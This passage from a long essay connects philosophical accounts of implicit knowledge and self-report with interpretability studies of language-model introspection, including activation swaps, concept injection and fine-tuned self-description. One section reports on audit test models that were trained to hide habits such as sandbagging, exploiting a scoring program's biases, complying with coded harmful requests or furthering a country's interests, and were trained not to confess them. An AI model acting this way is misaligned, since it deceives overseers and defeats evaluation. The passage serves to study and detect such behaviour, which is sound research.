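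A person's experience could also reflect reasons that the person is unable to give. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. The essay argues that Huck can still appreciate the moral reasons for helping through the way they feel to him. If so, his experience reflects his reasons, but that would not be enough to make his self-report faithful, because he would deny that they were good moral reasons if anyone asked.

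### Helping when others are present

Miller worries that morphological rationalism could support scepticism about our own motivating reasons, the reasons that actually move us. He draws on bystander studies, which show that people help less when others are present. Bibb Latané and colleagues reviewed 48 such studies in 1981.

| Type of study | People who helped when alone | People who helped in groups |
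|---|---|---|
| The others in the group worked for the experimenter | 75% | Under 53% |
| Everyone in the group was a real participant | 50% | 22% |

Groups can also look more helpful than they are, because each member is another potential helper. If 70% of people help when alone, at least one of two people acting independently should help 91% of the time, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Latané and John Darley compared pairs of friends against this 91%. The pairs seemed to do as well as people on their own, but they fell short of 91%, so the friends had inhibited each other.

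A bystander who does nothing may say that the situation didn't look serious, when in fact she was afraid of embarrassing herself. If moral principles can act from her standing structure without crossing her mind, so can a tendency to avoid embarrassment, and she then can't tell by reflection which of them moved her. Nicholas faces the same threat to self-knowledge. He may have turned back out of concern for Tom, to avoid an afternoon of guilt, or because he likes students to think well of him. He would probably cite concern for Tom in every case.

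One reply is that the presence of others can be evidence. If nobody else looks alarmed, the bystander has some reason to think nothing is wrong, and her report is incomplete but not false. This can't fully explain the effect of groups, because in a study Miller cites, people were also less willing to take coupons for a free burger when they were in a group. However, he notes that some groups inhibit helping much less or not at all, so a bystander's explanation will not always be wrong.

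Motives can also be mixed. Miller points out that someone who helps to stay in a good mood may also appreciate the importance of helping. Nicholas may therefore have acted from both concern and guilt.

Haidt's theory does not avoid the scepticism, since it implies that people are mistaken about their own reasons even more often. But the problem is more awkward for Horgan and Timmons, who want to defend ordinary reason-giving. They can still say that Nicholas may learn what moves him by noticing what he does when the circumstances change, for example when no student will ever know that he helped. However, a colleague who watched him closely could learn his motives in the same way, so this would not give him privileged access to them.

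### Is morphological content new to epistemology?

In 2014 the philosopher Jack Lyons raised a different objection, questioning Henderson and Horgan's claim that morphological content plays a role in justification that traditional theories had overlooked. He considered whether it might play this role in peripheral modules such as vision, or in the central processes that settle what a person believes.

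The visual system, for example, behaves as if light usually comes from above, which helps us tell bumps from hollows. A person who sees a bump doesn't seem to need evidence about the direction of light to be justified in believing the bump is there. Lyons concludes that morphological content in modules has no interesting epistemological role. He argues that traditional theories already recognise such content in central processes. They allow that Ana's belief about her neighbour's driving can support her belief that he is in, even when she isn't thinking about his driving.

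Henderson and Horgan can concede most of what Lyons says about modules, because information that is isolated from most of a person's beliefs doesn't meet their requirement of holism. His point about central processes is harder to answer. Traditional theories allow beliefs to be based on other beliefs that are not currently in mind, but they often leave open how this happens. Ana might have to recall the fact about the driving, if only unconsciously, or the fact might influence what she believes without being recalled at all. Morphological content offers an account of the second possibility.

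Lyons could reply that this is a matter for psychology and makes no difference to whether Ana's belief is justified, and he may be right. But it does affect her self-report. If she briefly recalled the fact, she might remember doing so, whereas if it influenced her without being recalled, she would have to work out afterwards that she had relied on it.

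## Weights, activations and text in language models

Nobody can check whether Ana briefly recalled her neighbour's driving habits or used them without recalling them. But researchers can record every number a language model computes between a question and its answer, and change some of those numbers to see how this affects the answer. Once they work out what the numbers represent, they can sometimes tell whether a piece of information became explicit in the model before it answered.

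### How a language model produces a word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. In "Ana's neighbour parked his car", for example, they can bring information about the neighbour to the position of "his". Other layers process the list at each position separately.

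After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by a fixed table of numbers, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The program that runs the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

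The lists are called activations, and the fixed numbers that transform them are called weights. Information can therefore be in the weights alone, in the activations but not the text, or in the text. These correspond roughly to a person's morphological content, an occurrent thought she keeps to herself, and what she says aloud.

The first match is loose because the weights hold everything the model learned in training, most of which is irrelevant to the text it is processing. Information is also not morphological when it starts in the weights but reaches the activations halfway through processing, as the location of the Eiffel Tower seems to.

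Many activations are also unlike thoughts. Some encode a word's part of speech or the number of characters in a line, which makes them more like Stich's subdoxastic states. A model's text differs from a person's speech because the model takes each token it produces as input before producing the next one, so the text also serves as its notes.

### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, if the first path puts the sum somewhere from 88 to 97 and the second finds that it ends in 5, only 95 fits. The estimate can be this rough because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with a given last digit.

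When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. This self-report is partly right, since the model did get the last digit from the 6 and the 9. But it did not carry anything, so the report is unfaithful about where the 9 in 95 came from.

The answers alone would hardly reveal this, because both methods give 95 when they work and can fail in the same way. A child who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a model whose estimate was ten too low.

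The mismatch is not very surprising. A model learns to add by predicting the answers to sums, but it can learn to explain addition from people's explanations of how they do it, so its explanation need not match its own method. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions failures to describe such mechanisms as one way models' self-reports can be inaccurate.

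The rough estimate and the last digit are activations, so they are explicit while the model is adding. The weights fix the procedure for producing and combining them, and the model can follow that procedure without representing it. The procedure is therefore unstated information in the standing structure, but it is not morphological content in Horgan's sense, because a way of adding is not evidence that the answer is 95. It is closer to Dennett's example of the know-how in a pocket calculator's circuits.

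### Texas on the way to Austin

The same researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model could have done something similar, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues built a second network that approximately reproduces the workings of a language model. It has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers labelled each feature they needed by looking at the texts that activate it, then traced which features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed the Texas features.

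The second network is only an approximation, so they checked the result by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. They then ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the California features. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

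"Texas" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but it was explicit because later layers used an internal state that represented it. An explanation from the model that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin would be faithful but incomplete, because it would leave out the shortcut.

The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas may have worked differently. The model used it to get from "Texas" to "Austin", and the first activation to represent the fact may have been the one for the answer. In that case, the fact linked two states without having a state of its own. If Ana did not recall that her neighbour drives everywhere, that knowledge would link the sight of his car to her belief in the same way.

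Both cases show only what can happen in a model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful examples to publish.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

An activation can be explicit without the model being able to report it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for activations that a model is ready to put into words.

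They measured how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's output at that position and later in the text. Because the effect depends on the text, they averaged it over a thousand short texts. Suppose, for example, that increasing one activation raises the score of the word "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 points in three texts. The average is 2, so increasing this activation tends to make the model output "spider". Increasing another activation raises the score by 6 points in one text and lowers it by 3 in each of the other two. The average is then 0, because this activation promotes the word only in particular contexts.

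In the real method, the averages fill a large table, *J*, for each layer. If *h* is the list of activations at that layer and *W* is the table that turns the model's final list into scores, then, apart from a rescaling step,

scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

The highest-scoring words are the ones the activations would, on average, lead the model to produce. The method also gives each token a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce it. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. They use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be formed by combining a few of these patterns, and compare it to the shared workspace that Baars's theory attributes to the brain.

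The J-space makes up a small part of the model's activations. It contains meaningful words only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the model to just before the end. At a typical position in these layers, about 25 patterns are active, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers counted features instead, at most about 15% were in the J-space.

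These figures measure the patterns' share of the activations, not their effect on the model's output. The researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activations for each item into a part inside the J-space, which held 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. When they replaced only the J-space part with another item's, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. A change of the same size to the rest did this in only 5% of trials.

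### Turning a spider into an ant

The method looks for activations that lead to words, so changing them affects the model's output, as expected. More surprisingly, changing them also affects reasoning that does not appear in the output. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs "8". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it output "6". Such swaps produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5, and on 54% in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

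The model can also use the same pattern for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. But across a wider range of subjects, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them there with patterns their method didn't find.

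They also removed the ten strongest patterns at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and find answers in a passage. On two-step questions, removing the patterns over the widest range of layers reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their queries, while they prepared their commentary. Outside researchers have therefore scrutinized the work, but the main experiments still need independent replication.

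### Counting without a number

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the J-space every time it uses a piece of information. In one experiment, they gave the model a Spanish passage that didn't name its language and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". In another, they gave it text with line breaks at a regular width and replaced patterns for numbers in the forties with patterns for numbers in the sixties.

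| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Give the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text and break the line | Break at about the right place | Break at the same place |

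Results were similar for the other passages they tried, eight in the language experiment and eleven in the line experiment.

No numbers appeared in the J-space while the model was only continuing the text and breaking lines. Similarly, the word "past" did not become active when the model continued a story in the past tense, but it did when the model was asked when the events took place.

Information outside the J-space can still be explicit, because the J-space divides some activations from others, whereas content is morphological only if no activation represents it. The length of a line, for example, changes with every line, so the model must keep track of it in activations, and the processes that break the line use them. The length is therefore explicit, though not in a form the model can report, like the unconscious representation that Lazarus and McCleary's subjects may have had of the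 shock syllables.

The line experiment also shows that a ready answer can mislead. The model outputs "46" when asked for the length, but that doesn't show that the number was in reportable form whenever the model broke a line. The same doubt applied to the listener's ready answers to questions about the trumpet joke.

The pattern for "Spanish" was active even while the model was continuing the Spanish passage, but changing it did not affect the continuation. If the model reported that it wrote in Spanish because the passage was in Spanish, it would cite the right information. But the activations behind this report would not be the ones that had guided its writing, and the two sets could stop matching, as they did after the swap.

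Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that do not need the J-space "automatic", and they suggest that this could define the word for language models. If it did, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be true by definition. They admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

### Explicit to whom?

A reasonable objection is that tools like these make information explicit to the researcher and not to the model. The clinic's diagnostic unit is an example. For a patient with a positive test at the first clinic, its activations are 1 and 0.09. A probability of 9% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 10. A researcher who knows that a positive test multiplies the odds by ten can divide by ten and get odds of about 1 to 100, which is a base rate of roughly 1%. But no part of the machine does this calculation, so the base rate is still implicit in the unit.

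Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to detect a particular piece of information in a language model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe may recover information that the model encodes but does not use. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the information is explicit.

Swapping activations is better evidence because it tests whether the rest of the model responds to the change. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, later layers produced California's capital. But the researchers still chose the labels, and a pattern labelled "spider" might also contain some information about the number 8, the number of legs a spider has. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by also swapping the answers. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used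 the animal to find the number of legs.

Even a successful swap shows only that some later process uses the information. The information may be explicit for that process but unavailable for a report, as the line length was.

The tools can also miss explicit information. The Jacobian lens has patterns only for single tokens, so "photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot", and an idea without a short name may not show up at all.

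### The four conditions

Language models easily meet the condition about standing structure, because their weights do not change while they answer a question. Information in the prompt does not meet this condition, even if the model relies on it throughout. Researchers can test the causal condition by editing the weights and seeing whether the answer changes, as in the Eiffel Tower experiments that Budding discusses.

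The condition that the information must bear holistically on a belief is harder to apply, because it is unclear whether models have beliefs. But if we treat their answers as beliefs, nothing in their design rules out meeting this condition, since models have the intermediate layers that the clinic's unit lacks.

The main difficulty is finding information that meets this condition and also stays implicit. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, information that could be combined with many different questions, such as which country was under discussion, generally had to pass through the J-space, where it was explicit. Information used elsewhere served narrow purposes, such as breaking lines. If this is true in general, language models fit Cherniak's view better than Horgan's, because Cherniak holds that a stored belief must be retrieved before it can have an effect. But these experiments mostly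 changed the subject of the question, not the background knowledge the model applied to it.

Another of their examples is more promising for Horgan. A user writes that he has taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and that his pain is gone. As the model reads about his pain, the words "safe" and "safely" are active in it if he took 1,000 milligrams, but "unsafe" and "dangerous" are active if he took 8,000. The model must have used information about how much Tylenol is dangerous. This information is evidence for the verdict, and how strongly it supports that verdict should depend on other facts, such as whether he took the 8,000 milligrams at once or over a week.

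Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether the model represented the safe limit explicitly before reaching its verdict. The word "maximum" was also active for the smaller dose, which suggests that it may have. Researchers could look for activations that represent the limit and change them to see whether the verdict changes. They could also edit the weights to raise the limit. If editing the weights changed the verdict but a thorough search found no activation that represented the limit, the limit would be a good candidate for morphological content. The search could never be conclusive, because the activations might represent the limit in a form that existing tools cannot read.

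The regress that arose for memory retrieval also applies to language models, because a model needs weights to compute any activation that represents what its weights embody. Some information therefore has to stay implicit, but it could be information about what to bring into the J-space rather than evidence such as the safe limit for a drug. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not yet understand how this selection works.

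If asked why it was worried, the model might reply that 8,000 milligrams is far above the safe limit. That report would probably be faithful wherever the limit was stored, because the verdict could hardly have depended on anything else. But if the limit was only in the weights, the model would have had to work out the explanation when asked, as Ana would if she had never recalled her neighbour's driving habits.

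## Tests of language models' reports about themselves

A model might explain that it called 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol dangerous because the dose is above the safe limit, but anyone could guess that reason. To get better evidence, researchers give a model a habit, preference or internal state that nobody could guess, then test whether the model can describe it.

### Habits learned from examples

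Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, further training that slightly changes a finished model's weights. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on conversations in which it always recommends the riskier of two investments, though no conversation mentions its attitude to risk. They then ask the model, in a new conversation, whether it is cautious. The question doesn't reveal the answer, and the conversation contains no earlier replies, so if the model says that it likes risk, the information must have come from its weights. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models can sometimes describe behaviour they have learned from examples.

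A correct answer would mean that information in the standing structure had become reportable, though perhaps only in response to a question. The clinic's unit outputs the base rate for an untested patient but leaves it implicit for a tested one. Similarly, a question about risk may produce activations that do not occur when the model chooses an investment. A liking for risk is not evidence for any belief, so it isn't morphological content in Horgan's sense. But if a model could never report anything that is only in its weights, it could not report morphological content either.

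Models often fail such tests unless researchers train them to pass. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, to have known habits. One version always bought the cheapest home, another brought up tidal pools in any context, and a third played down fire risks. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any version to make it describe its habit.

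*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a formula for this task. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and τ for the change that fine-tuning made, the weights of the new version are

θ = θ₀ + τ

The adapter has to make the model describe the effect of τ in words. When researchers attach the adapter to a version of the model that wasn't used in the adapter's training, the adapter can't already contain the answer, so the model has to get it from τ.

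Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have worrying habits, such as subtly furthering Russia's geopolitical interests, and were trained not to confess to them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time. The next-best method achieved 53%, and the best method that examined a model's internal workings achieved 44%.

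The reports were often incomplete. Nine other models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. A program that summarised the adapter's reports identified the models' willingness to comply in 57.8% of runs, but the reports did not mention the code. Another model had learned dozens of ways to exploit the biases of a program that scored its answers. It reported 16 of 52 of these with the adapter and two without it, but never reported their shared aim of getting high scores.

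There were also false alarms. Two models had learned to sandbag, which means hiding their abilities in tests. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses included a claim of some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that did not sandbag. Such claims were only about twice as common from the models that sandbagged. If one model in ten sandbags, a single claim raises the probability that a given model is sandbagging from 10% to about 19%.

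Because an adapter adds weights to a model, it is debatable whether a model with one is reporting on itself. In tests on a family of smaller models, models without an adapter described their habits less than 10% of the time, whatever their size. With an adapter, the success rate rose with model size, from 37.7% for the smallest to 77.3% for the largest. These results show that a small addition can put information from the weights into words, but not that the original model could have done so. They also don't show privileged access, because nobody trained a different model to read the same weights for comparison.

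### Preferences that nobody stated

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues adapted the human studies of decision weights to language models. They fine-tuned models on choices that followed randomly generated preferences and found that the models could report these preferences accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and colleagues used the same design to study when this ability appears.

Their models made choices on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with five preferences about one kind of object. A preference is a number from −100 to 100, and an object's score for a character is the sum, over its five features, of

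preference × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines. Suppose his preference is −100 for noise and −30 for a high price, and the machines range from 40 to 80 decibels and from $300 to $900. A 50-decibel machine that costs $800 gets −25 for noise and −25 for price, a total of −50. A 70-decibel machine that costs $400 gets −75 and −5, a total of −80. If the machines are otherwise alike, the model should choose the quieter one for him.

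The training examples contained choices but never stated the preferences behind them. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each feature. The model could not see its earlier choices, and it could not rely on common sense because the preferences were random, so a character might, for example, like noisy washing machines.

Atkinson and colleagues trained five sizes of the openly available model Qwen3. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, began to describe the new preferences correctly. The researchers then compared two copies of this model from different stages of a further training run. The earlier copy's choices correlated well with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated poorly with the preferences its choices revealed (0.25). In the later copy, the first correlation rose only to 0.92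 while the second rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

So a network can use a preference reliably for some time before it can report it. In Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the earlier copy had knowledge in the system that was not yet available to the system. The ability to report a preference does not always follow. Two of the smaller models ended up with reports that tended to be the opposite of their real preferences, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain why.

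Even the accurate reports may not come from observing a decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that Plunkett's team acknowledged that the models might be drawing on stored self-knowledge. Training might strengthen Samsa's aversion to noise and separately store the fact that he dislikes it. The report would then be correct without being grounded, as when the clinic's machine prints the stored sentence "the disease is rare here". Researchers can test for this by changing the behaviour and seeing whether the report changes with it.

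### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

Li and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own processing. The researchers had already established the answers, which depend on the weights, by other means. In one task, a model received an internal feature and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. For example, the answer might be "city names" for a feature that is active at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris".

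In another task, the model had to predict whether its answer would change, and to what, if researchers replaced some of its activations on "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of". In the last task, a multiple-choice question ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to say what it would answer without the hint.

Li and colleagues also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how Qwen3-8B would behave in the last two tasks. The table shows how often each model's explanation was exactly right.

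| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Effect of swapped activations | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when about half the answers actually changed.

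Training might still teach a model to recite explanations that happen to fit. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B to explain the effect of hints, using explanations that were correct for the original model. The training also changed the model's behaviour slightly, so some of these explanations became false. In those cases, a model that merely recited what it had learned would have described its old behaviour, but Qwen3-8B's explanations favoured its current behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging people's conduct and 63% in one about refusing requests.

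This happened only if the researchers limited how much the behaviour changed during training, by having the training minimise

error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The explanations fitted the original model better than the current one when λ was zero, but the reverse was true when λ was 0.005 or more. Guo and colleagues think that the training explanations must stay true of the model often enough for it to learn the connection between explanation and behaviour. When they varied the share of true explanations by replacing some with random false ones, the effect appeared if at least 70% were true at the time and disappeared at 60% or below.

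But the effect also appeared when all the explanations came from a Llama model, whose behaviour matched the trained model's only about 55% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with a general threshold of 70%, although random errors may disrupt the effect more than another model's consistent differences do. Guo and colleagues also report that varying the learning rate produced evidence against their hypothesis. The evidence that explanations can follow behaviour is stronger than the evidence about why they do.

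The strongest evidence against recitation comes from invented questions about meaningless subjects. The model learned answers to these questions but received no explanations of how hints affected those answers, yet it explained the effect correctly 90.5% of the time. A similar model that had never seen the questions did no better than chance at explaining the answers.

### Injecting a thought

All these reports concern standing facts about a model, such as what it prefers or how it would respond. Lindsey asked whether models can also report a passing state. He counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

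1. It must be accurate.
2. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model because its training taught it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
3. The state must influence the report internally. This excludes a model that works out its state by reading what it has already written.
4. The model must represent the fact that it is in that state, before or while it reports it.

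The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate activations that make a model likely to say "love", then ask it what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then complete the sentence with the word it is already likely to say. The report would be true, but the model may not have recognised its state until it produced the word.

Lindsey tested whether language models could detect a concept injected into their activations. For the word "dust", for instance, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. He counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect something, and then named the concept. The claim had to come first so that the model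 could not have noticed the injection by reading its own answer.

Claude Opus 4.1, a model Anthropic released in 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the publicly released models Lindsey tested claimed to detect a thought in any of 100 trials. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered "no", so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain its success. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only so that it could talk about the concept. Lindsey tested this by asking it to choose a topic to talk about if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to bring up the concept. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

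But the model usually failed. In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had affected its words, but the model did not report it. The model also detected injections much more easily when Lindsey explained the set-up. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Even successful answers contained details that he could not check, such as claims about how the thought felt, and the model may have made these up.

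Another of his experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended photographs they had rejected. Lindsey inserted an unsuitable word such as "bread" as though the model had said it, then asked whether the model had intended it. The model would normally call the word an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it would accept the word as intended. The model apparently compared the word with its earlier activations, and Lindsey could mislead it by changing them.

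These experiments show that a model's reports can sometimes depend on its temporary states. They don't show that it can report information that stays implicit in its weights, because an injected thought is an activation and therefore already explicit. The experiments also differ from normal use, in which nobody adds patterns to a model's activations.

### Could an outsider do as well?

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves. They fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information did.

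Binder and colleagues acknowledged that a model could do this by simulating itself. For example, a model asked for the second letter of the answer it would give to a question can work out the answer internally and read off the letter, without knowing anything about how it reached the answer. The clinic's machine could find the base rate in much the same way.

Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed in 2025 that introspection must give more reliable results than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, self-simulation would not count as privileged access if the third party could run a copy of the model.

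The objection also applies to the hint experiments. Qwen3-8B can answer the question without the hint to see what it would have said, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has to predict another model's answer. This could explain the 25-percentage-point gap between them. The resulting explanation could still be faithful, because comparing answers with and without the hint is a good way to test whether the hint made a difference. However, the model has to know which factor to vary, and it did not have to discover this itself because the researchers asked about the hint.

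How well one model describes another's internal features depends on how similar their activations are. Li and colleagues had the much larger Llama-3.1-70B describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. A judging program rated the larger model's descriptions 63.9 out of 100, compared with 76.2 for the smaller model's descriptions of its own features. The larger model's score rose to 74.1 when it began with a table of numbers that translated the smaller model's activations into the larger model's format, so most of its disadvantage had come from the translation.

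Song and colleagues found something similar when they tested models' knowledge of language, such as which sentences a model treats as grammatical. Similar models could report on each other about as well as on themselves, so most of the apparent advantage of a model's reports about itself came from similarity between models.

In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences with labels that depended on the models' own activations, then asked them to predict the labels of new sentences. They took success as evidence of introspection. But in one version, the activations reflected whether a sentence described something unethical, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. A model could therefore predict the label by judging the sentence, and an outsider could do the same without a language model. When Singh and colleagues removed this clue by using an arbitrary pattern of activations,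 accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

This failure is only limited evidence that the model can't report its internal states, because the arbitrary pattern may have had no role in its processing. Similarly, a person's inability to report a random mixture of signals in her brain would not show that she can't report her thoughts. Singh and colleagues have a better argument against the original result, based on another version of the task. In that version, a simple classifier did as well as the model or better, using only the numbers the model looks up for each word before processing the sentence. Success there therefore doesn't require access to later activations.

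They found the same in a 2026 study of conflicts between what a model had learned and what its prompt claimed, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to say which of three groups its internal response belonged to. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time on one measure and 54% on another. A classifier that saw only the two names in each claim, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% and 55% of the time.

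### Noticing that something is odd

Concept injection avoids this problem, because the prompt doesn't contain the injected concept. But Singh and colleagues caution that an injection makes a model's activations unusual, so a model that could detect only that something was odd might give the same answers as one that recognised an injection.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but they did not alter its activations. Two openly available models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern of detecting some injections with very few false alarms. Both often reported an injected thought in the new trials too. When Singh and colleagues added a separate answer option for interference through the prompt, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

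The researchers could not run this test on Lindsey's version of Claude. His criterion for success was also stricter in one respect, because the model had to name the concept. But injecting a pattern for "dust" makes the model more likely to produce the word "dust". A model could therefore detect that something is odd and then produce the most likely word, which would usually be the right one.

Singh and colleagues compare this with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of the activations exceeds a threshold. The rule could be reliable without representing that the system is in an altered state, so it would fail Lindsey's last criterion. They conclude that nobody has yet shown that language models monitor their own states in this demanding sense.

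A self-report can be faithful without meeting the stricter definition of introspection. If a threshold rule produces the report "someone injected a thought" and an injection was the cause, the report is faithful, whatever the rule represents. But the same report is wrong about the cause when a prompt made the model's state unusual. The new trials therefore show that these models' reports can be unfaithful, even if one rejects the stricter definition. They don't show that the models can't introspect, because a system might recognise what it is thinking without knowing where the thought came from.

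Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight openly available models with up to 15 billion weights and found no sign that they could report changes to their computation. While a model was working on an ordinary test question, he altered some of its activations and asked whether its computation had changed. In matched control trials, he asked the model whether its computation had changed without altering anything.

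The main measure is the probability that an altered trial gets a higher detection score than a control trial, with ties counting as half. The models scored about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials, where chance is 0.5. But a simple classifier reading the activations distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. When it read deeper layers, it made no errors on the 48 examples Ferrara had held out for testing.

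Because a classifier may find information that a model can't use, Ferrara also fine-tuned one of the models to report such alterations. In tests with the same kind of alteration but new random patterns, the fine-tuned model answered correctly in all 100 altered trials and all 100 controls. So the information was available in the original model's activations, and a small change to the weights was enough to let the model use it in its answers.

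The original version of this model, Qwen2.5-7B, almost always answered that nothing had changed, but it expressed less confidence in this answer when something had. Its confidence distinguished altered trials from controls with a score of 0.647 by the same measure. The confidence expressed in a self-report can therefore contain information that the yes-or-no answer leaves out.

Ferrara's result doesn't contradict Lindsey's. Ferrara's alterations did not correspond to particular concepts, and Lindsey found that Claude rarely noticed random patterns, even when they were much stronger than his usual injections. The figure of 0.5007 comes from only two models, each with about seven billion weights, and the comparison of all eight models used just 508 pairs of trials. Changing how unreadable answers were scored shifted the main estimate by far more than its distance from chance. The result is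 good evidence that those two models could not usefully report meaningless changes, but weak evidence about larger models or meaningful changes.

### Does the report use the same structure as the decision?

Comparing a model's self-reports with its behaviour shows whether the reports are correct, but not why. Atkinson and colleagues therefore looked inside their models to see whether decisions and self-reports depended on the same learned weights. If both depend on the weights that store Samsa's aversion to noise, changing those weights should change both. That result would show that the report is grounded, and researchers could test for it without understanding the report.

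Researchers trained small adapters to give the earlier and later copies of their 32-billion-parameter model a new character's preferences, and repeated this to make 32 pairs. Both models in a pair learned from the same choices and chose well, but only the one built on the later copy described its preferences accurately.

The researchers estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to decisions and to reports, which gave two lists of numbers for each model. They compared the lists by cosine similarity:

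similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (length of the first list × length of the second)

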